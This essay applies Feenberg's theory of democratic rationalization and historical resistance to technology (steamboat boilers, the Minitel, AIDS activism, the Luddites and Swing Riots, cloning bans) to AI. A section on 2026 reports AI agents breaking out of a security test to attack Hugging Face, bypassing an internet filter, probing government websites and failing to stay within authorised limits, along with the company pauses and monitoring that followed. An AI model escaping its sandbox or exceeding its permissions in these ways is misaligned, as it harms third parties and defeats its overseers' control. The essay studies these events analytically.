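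Something else therefore has to decide the design, and often it is the interests of the people in charge. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, uses "operational autonomy" to mean managers' freedom to make technical choices without consulting the workers and neighbours those choices affect. Managers tend to pick designs that preserve this freedom. An assembly line, for example, sets the pace of work for people who have little stake in the firm. Members of a workers' cooperative, who would set their own pace, might not regard the assembly line as progress.

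The choice then becomes part of what Feenberg calls the technical code, the standards and specifications that define a proper version of a technology. Engineers take the code as given and look for efficient designs within it. Nobody now counts the thickness of a boiler's wall as an added cost of safety, and a manufacturer who made it thinner to save money would commit a crime. The finished design looks like the product of efficiency alone because people have forgotten the earlier argument about what it had to do.

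People who had no part in that argument can reopen it. They usually begin by complaining in ordinary language, and experts turn the complaint into a specification. Feenberg gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. The scientist's instruments detected lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while the residents saw it as a threat to their children and a symptom of racial discrimination. The scientist and the residents could still work together to get rid of it.

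When Parliament debated a factory bill in 1844, Lord Ashley wanted to limit the work of women and children. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, warned that shorter hours would be "fatal" in competition with foreign manufacturers. Parliament took decades to get young children out of the factories, but Feenberg points out that the predicted disaster never came. Children went to school and started work later with more skill, and engineers designed machines for these more skilled workers. The example is a useful answer to anyone who says that competition rules out a reform, but it is not conclusive, because British industry was far ahead of its rivals in 1844 and could bear the cost more easily than a country in close competition.

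Communist industry is a harder problem for Feenberg. The Soviet Union got rid of private owners, yet its factories were about as hierarchical as Western ones, which suggests that modern industry requires hierarchy. Feenberg replies that the Soviets copied Western machines and management methods, and that the bias in the designs came with them. This is plausible, since Lenin recommended Taylor's methods. But Soviet planners had about seventy years to design something else, so they probably also liked control from above.

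### Boilers, the Minitel and AIDS trials

Steamboats carried much of America's traffic in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. Feenberg puts the death toll from steamboat accidents between 1816 and 1852 at 5,000. Passengers kept travelling in growing numbers, which the owners took as a sign of confidence, but politicians found they could win votes by demanding safety. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, and its researchers blew some up in a quarry.

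The U.S. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838, after an explosion on a boat near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law gave no criteria for an inspection, and owners paid the inspectors five dollars a visit. In August 1852 Congress passed a much stricter law for passenger boats. Inspectors had to test every boiler once a year with water at more than its working pressure, and at one and a half times that pressure for high-pressure boilers. The law set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach.

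Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the rate of boiler explosions per person-mile travelled on the western rivers. They found no effect from the 1838 law, but the 1852 law seems to have had a large one. Based on the earlier trend, they expected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853, and the actual figure was about 0.0022. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an expected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022.

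But the rate had already fallen by more than nine-tenths between 1825 and 1851. Builders had made many small improvements, such as a separate pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while the boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened. Western boat owners also supported parts of the 1852 law, because it made the government pay for inspections.

Feenberg writes that a law would hardly have been necessary if technical progress had determined the outcome. The figures from Langlois and colleagues suggest that he underestimates the role of ordinary technical progress. They still support his main point, since builders could have made safer boilers than they did, and Congress required them to do so.

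The French telephone company planned the Minitel as an information service, but users made it a social medium as well, without asking anyone. The Minitel was a small terminal that the company offered its subscribers in the 1980s. The company feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. Some users concluded that they ought to be able to talk to each other on it, and many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, often in search of companionship or sex. Feenberg adds in *From Information to Communication* that the company's own design decisions had left room for this. Messaging never took over the whole network, and in 1988 it made up about 17 per cent of traffic.

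AIDS patients had to change the minds of doctors and regulators. In the early 1980s AIDS had no effective treatment, and an experimental drug was often a patient's only hope. Researchers kept most patients out of trials, partly to protect them. Feenberg argues that patients could challenge their exclusion together because many already belonged to networks formed around gay rights.

In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration. Over the next few years the agency let some patients who could not join a trial take experimental drugs, and activists won seats on committees that planned the trials. They also persuaded researchers to accept trial participants who were taking other medicines. Not all activists kept pushing for faster access. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group urged the agency to require a larger trial before approving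 a new drug.

Feenberg calls changes like these democratic rationalization, meaning changes in technical design won by the people it affects. The term responds to the German sociologist Max Weber, who used "rationalization" for the spread of calculation and control through social life. Weber thought it led to an "iron cage" of bureaucracy, and on his view protest against it could only be irrational. The AIDS activists are a good counterexample, because they learned enough about trials to argue with researchers over how to run them. The Minitel fits the definition more loosely, since its users changed the terminal's use more than its design.

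### Whether the reforms add up

Each of these victories concerned a single technology, while thousands of other designs went unchallenged. Feenberg agrees that protests are temporary and form around one issue, but he thinks people underestimate their combined effect because they forget where successful reforms came from. Many of the environmental movement's early demands are now standard engineering practice, whereas the campaign against vaccines stays in the news. He may well be right, but he says only that a proper history would show it. Until someone writes that history, it remains possible that the cases he cites were unusually successful.

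People also need access and bargaining power. AIDS patients had the support of organisations, but the households in Klein and Kleinman's example did not know that a more efficient lamp was possible. Feenberg concedes that capitalism puts serious obstacles in the public's way, and that people can almost never intervene before a technology is released. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling's argument that the public should help choose which technologies to pursue. Earlier involvement would help, but companies would have to allow it or governments would have to require it.

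Some critics say Feenberg divides people too neatly into managers with power and everyone else without it. He answers that many technical methods date from a time when workers and communities had no voice, and that some firms, such as Exxon, Purdue, Volkswagen and Boeing, still profit from ignoring the public. Others say political conflict is the wrong model for technology, because engineers and the public often find a solution together. Feenberg accepts that the best outcome is a new design that satisfies both sides, such as the electric car, which commuters and environmentalists can both support. But he thinks companies often join the discussion only under political pressure.

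A substantivist would say, however, that this kind of reform extends the system. An electric car still needs roads, car parks and a power grid. Safer boilers presumably made people more willing to travel by steamboat, AIDS patients won more medical treatment, and the French telephone company charged for chat by the minute.

Feenberg thinks this objection is too abstract. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Feenberg answers that efficient weapons and efficient medicines are different things. He also argues in *Critical Constructivism* that every new rule takes away some of managers' freedom to ignore other people, so enough rules would amount to democratic control.

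Feenberg's reply defeats the claim that reforms change nothing. If every reform that works counts as more technique, no evidence could ever count against Ellul. But people can gain influence over a system while becoming less able to live without it, and Feenberg's reply does not address that possibility. Their dependence would make their influence more important, because losing it would do them more harm.

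### GPT-4o's users and Character.AI's critics

AI systems have technical codes too. Developers decide which behaviour to reward, which models to offer and who may use them. These decisions can look like engineering or business necessity until somebody objects.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and on the same day removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warmer manner. Within about a day the chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier, and Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o for good.

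As with the Minitel, users valued something that the company had underestimated. But OpenAI kept the power to decide. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and it removed the model in February despite new protests. What users asked for may also not have been good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Feenberg accepts that the public sometimes makes bad decisions.

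Parents achieved a bigger change at Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked to one of its chatbots for months, died by suicide. Other families sued too. In late October 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors, and that same week the company announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

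This is a clearer case of democratic rationalization, because people with no role in the design forced the company to change it. As with the boilers, deaths led to public anger and then to political action. But boilermakers had to build stronger boilers, while Character.AI excluded teenagers and did not promise them a safe chatbot. One reason may be that an engineer can specify the thickness of an iron plate, but developers cannot reliably specify what a trained model will say. The teenagers who liked the service had no more say than before.

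### When the system no longer needs its users

Several of these groups had leverage because somebody needed their cooperation. AIDS researchers needed patients to take the pills as instructed, and some patients who feared getting a placebo shared their pills or had them analysed. The Minitel's chat services were worthless without people to chat. ChatGPT's subscribers could cancel. This leverage disappears if a system can run without the cooperation of the people it affects, as some AI systems already do, including models that screen tenants for landlords.

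Steamboat passengers and Garcia, however, relied on legislators and courts. The passengers never boycotted the boats, and Garcia was not trying to win back a service. Feenberg's method can therefore work when a company doesn't need its users, provided that a public authority will listen and experts can turn a complaint into a specification.

AI could weaken both conditions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the authority would no longer need its citizens, in which case it might stop listening to them. If AI systems did most of the engineering, people might have to rely on those systems to correct the faults they were complaining about.

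Feenberg's own theory supports the same conclusion. Operational autonomy grows when managers need fewer people's consent, and Feenberg says that deskilling takes away workers' ability to contest power. The successes he cites come from societies that still depended on people's work. They are good evidence against Ellul's belief that nobody can direct technical change, but we can infer little from them about an economy that could do without most workers.

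The boiler laws suggest that, while people still have influence, they could set up inspection of AI systems that is independent of the developers. Under the 1838 law, boat owners paid the inspectors, and the law had no measurable effect. After 1852 the government paid them, and they could protect passengers who had no bargaining power. Independent inspectors of AI systems could similarly protect people on whom those systems no longer depended. They would need continued government pay and tests as informative as filling a boiler with water under pressure.

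## Whether resistance and restraint change the course of a technology

Jedlička expects people to push back against AI, as steamboat passengers, AIDS patients and bereaved parents did against other technologies. His paper is the most direct application of the determinism charge to gradual AI scenarios, chiefly those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He uses "determinist" partly to describe a way of building scenarios, in which a writer extends technical trends forward and depicts society as absorbing the results.

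Jedlička's main complaint is that both scenarios include only positive feedback, in which a change has effects that add to it, as when automation weakens unions and so makes further automation easier. He argues that they leave out negative feedback, in which the effects hold the change back, as when people who lose their jobs elect a government that taxes automation. He also thinks they treat the public as onlookers, neglect organised conflict, and assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

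Several processes could supply the missing feedback. People act on what they believe, so a sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on AI companies, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. Some people may grow attached to AI companions, while others resent systems that seem to limit their freedom. Jedlička also thinks that the European Union's tradition of job protection and social security may soften the shock there, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people hear about it.

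The claim that these accounts contain "only positive feedback" goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether the state, the market and public opinion might correct one another, and give reasons to expect these corrections to fail. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots and wars, but they speed up the collapse. Jedlička is right that neither account explains when opposition would slow AI down and when it would make matters worse. He doesn't fully explain this either, and he admits that he hasn't turned his list of mechanisms into a procedure for constructing scenarios.

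### A break caused by expectation

Writers on AI often use "singularity" for a point at which machines surpass people and society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička distinguishes a technological singularity, which is the arrival of such machines, from a social singularity, which is a break in social life caused by people expecting them. The social singularity may come first. For example, a government that expected AI to replace most workers within five years might ban the training of larger models, and so prevent the replacement it expected.

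Jedlička reserves the term "social singularity" for responses strong enough to redirect AI's development, so nobody can identify one until it has succeeded. The term covers changes in either direction. Investors who pay for data centres because they expect far more capable systems are acting on an expectation, just as protesters are, and have probably had more effect so far.

He concedes that governments may suppress a revolt and entrench the existing order for decades, or that society may follow a gradual path for years before unrest interrupts it. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns that they may not escape one involving machines more intelligent than people. He also accepts that people could lose control permanently even if they lived in peace with such machines. He therefore disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about how likely resistance is to work,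 and history offers some evidence on that.

### Stocking frames and threshing machines

People have resisted machines in the past because of what they expected the machines to do. In 1791 a farmer in Wimbledon, then a rural parish outside London, installed one of the new threshing machines and offered to thresh his neighbours' grain too. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, reports that the local labourers foresaw the consequences and threatened revenge and arson.

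The Luddites of Nottinghamshire mostly objected to how employers used machines. In early 1811 some knitters removed wires from stocking frames and left the wires in churches, to be kept there until their employers, the hosiers, agreed to fair terms. That November, attackers at one hosier's house destroyed the wide frames, which let employers replace men with lower-paid women, and left the standard frames alone.

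In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that could replace them. Within a fortnight, they or frightened owners had put most of the frames around Leeds out of use, except in the largest mills. But soldiers helped to defend a large mill at Rawfolds in April 1812, and two of the attackers died. By then, Parliament had made frame-breaking punishable by death. Griffin thinks repression and the croppers' failure against the large mills effectively ended organised machine-breaking in the clothing trades.

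In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) accepted that attacks on machines could not have stopped industrial capitalism, but found that they could keep machines out of a district for years. Wiltshire's cloth workers rioted against finishing machines in 1802. Petitioners in 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had had none of these machines during the war with France, and complained that their number was now rising every day.

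Hobsbawm also argued that innovating employers won because the state took their side. After weavers rioted in the West of England in 1726–27, Parliament approved an agreement that gave them much of what they wanted. The government later sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites. The adoption of the machines therefore depended partly on a political choice, although a government that protected the croppers for long might have lost the cloth trade to a country that did not.

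The largest wave of machine-breaking came in the countryside. Farm labourers earned up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a flail. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy these machines, and over the next two years more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking followed in 45 counties. People called them the Swing Riots, after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name signed on threatening letters. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

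Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolution in France also contributed to the riots, so it is unclear how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, estimated the machines' effect across 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate them. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one.

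That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot might have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict machine ownership. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, though before 1830 they had been about as peaceful as the others. Using only the differences in ownership predicted by soil, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The simple comparison, with some controls, gives about 0.4.

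The larger figure is hard to take literally. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements, so one recorded machine may represent several. The poor harvest of 1830 might also have hit wheat-growing parishes hardest for reasons unrelated to machines. Still, the study is good evidence that the machines were an important cause of the riots.

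*Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017, revised 2019), an earlier version of the journal article, also examined what happened after the riots. Between 1832 and 1853, a parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42 per cent more threshing and mowing machines than a parish where riots had occurred. It also had a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots. But the paper again measured adoption by advertisements, and farmers whose neighbours burned machines had good reason not to advertise theirs. The text of the later journal article omits this result.

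Hobsbawm had reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. He thought the labourers of 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He could not tell how far the labourers had caused this, since many farmers disliked the machines too. In parts of Wiltshire, farmers put their own machines in the open for the crowd to destroy.

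The riots therefore seem to have delayed the adoption of the threshing machine where they broke out, perhaps by a generation, while other places went ahead with it. Steam-driven threshers became common later in the century. The riots may also have helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more men but to hardly any farm labourers.

### Cloning and nuclear power

Human cloning is the best example of a technology that people have stopped. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and within a few years many countries had banned human cloning. Thirty years after Dolly's birth, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person.

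This restraint required giving up little, though. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so anyone cloning a person could expect many miscarriages and sick babies, and infertile couples had other options. Barnett and colleagues add that cloning could give a country an advantage only after decades. The bans stopped the cloning of people but moved the work to other uses. Companies now clone cattle, horses and pets, and in 2013 a team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos.

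In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. One person had been able to break the norm against such editing, but the Chinese government still chose to enforce it even though it was competing hard in biotechnology.

Austria's restraint on nuclear power was more expensive. The country finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in a referendum in November 1978 voters narrowly decided against opening it, and it has never run. That decision has held for almost half a century, but it did not bind other countries. Neighbouring Czechoslovakia went on building reactors, and Austria has imported electricity from countries that have them.

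In the United States, the effect of protest on nuclear power is harder to separate from the effect of price. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. After the accident, regulators required better safety equipment and training, which changed the plants that remained. Restraint that depends on cheap alternatives can weaken when a customer will pay more. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 and which its owner planned to restart.

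Barnett and colleagues dismiss the example of nuclear power because other fuels could replace it. This explains why Austria could manage without its reactor, but not why voters gave up a plant they had already paid for. Rivalry may be the more important difference between nuclear power and AI. No foreign country could use reactors to take over Austria's industries or defeat its army, but many governments fear that a rival could use AI to do something like that.

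### Pauses and brakes in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an August statement quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Product work and other research continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

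According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August. Six days later it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

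Later that month OpenAI paused training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

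President Donald Trump took the opposite position, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Three days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

Jedlička's supporters can point out that alarming behaviour led two leading companies to hold back within weeks, which is the kind of negative feedback he found missing. Defenders of the gradual scenarios can answer that OpenAI restarted its largest run, released a stronger model and met a president who refused to slow anyone down. Both positions are consistent with these events, because a gradual scenario can include short interruptions and Jedlička allows that resistance may fail. Restraint would favour one side over the other only if it lasted, required substantial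 sacrifice and bound competitors.

The August pause was temporary, as OpenAI intended. OpenAI says it had also paused access to an internal model earlier, after unwanted behaviour, and restored it after writing new tests and strengthening the safeguards. Pauses like these change how a company develops AI more than whether it does. The September pause and the shelving had no announced end date, but by early October they were at most about two weeks old, so it was too early to judge them.

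The new safeguards may be better evidence of restraint than the pauses. Fortune reports OpenAI's estimate that they add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. A company needs that extra computing for as long as it keeps the safeguards, while a pause delays its work by a few weeks. But another attack like the one on Hugging Face could cost more than the safeguards do, so keeping them may simply be good business.

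They also depend on people who can judge what the models are doing. OpenAI says its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. If AI systems came to make that judgement, people would have less control over when a pause begins.

The evidence is weakest that one company's restraint binds its competitors. Google announced a new leading model two days after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a modest exception, but either company can withdraw. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* asks California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training. This would bind the rivals that the law covers, but OpenAI has an interest in the change because it already pays for monitoring and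 its rivals may not.

None of these measures came from a mass movement. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and union bargaining, and he concedes that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Executives decided to pause, so the events of 2026 are better evidence that companies respond to frightening incidents than that the public can make them respond. The claim that competition defeats restraint would be much weaker if a company kept its best model off the market for a year while a rival sold an equally good one, and stronger if each new incident led to a shorter pause than the last.

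### Resistance by people nobody needs

Kulveit and colleagues also reply that resistance works because states and firms need people, so it should weaken as AI replaces them. Hobsbawm's history partly supports this. Employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and workers had little reason to object. By the time trade worsened, new workers were running the machines, and the old hand-workers could do little except break things at random. The cloth finishers resisted longer because they still controlled much of the supply of skilled labour after some of the work had been mechanised.

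The farm labourers of 1830 fit this pattern less well. They were among the weakest workers in England, and Hobsbawm thought they achieved the most. But farmers who did not need them for threshing in January still needed them to bring in the harvest. The labourers also lived close enough to burn the farmers' barns, and many farmers and magistrates sympathised with them.

Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to contain a revolt. He thinks history makes serious revolt likely, and he may be right. But his precedents can't show that a revolt would succeed against such forces, because the soldiers who suppressed the Luddites and the Swing rioters could have refused their orders.

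The cloning bans show that restraint does not always depend on anyone's labour. Legislators passed them because the public was appalled and little was at stake economically. Legislators might restrain some uses of AI for the same reasons if they still answered to voters, but stopping the automation of work would cost far more.

In a post for LSE's business blog, Caprettini and Voth recommend welfare and alternative jobs rather than slowing the adoption of new machines. This might well prevent riots, but it could also remove some of the pressure that Jedlička expects to redirect AI, because people who live on state payments would have less reason to revolt.

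Alternative jobs may also be scarce. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between threshing machines and riots was only about a third as strong near industrial towns as farther away, probably because labourers near towns could leave for other work. If AI could do nearly every job, displaced workers would have no equivalent place to find work. This evidence suggests they would have more reason to resist than the labourers of 1830 had, but employers would no longer need their labour, as farmers in 1830 still did at harvest.
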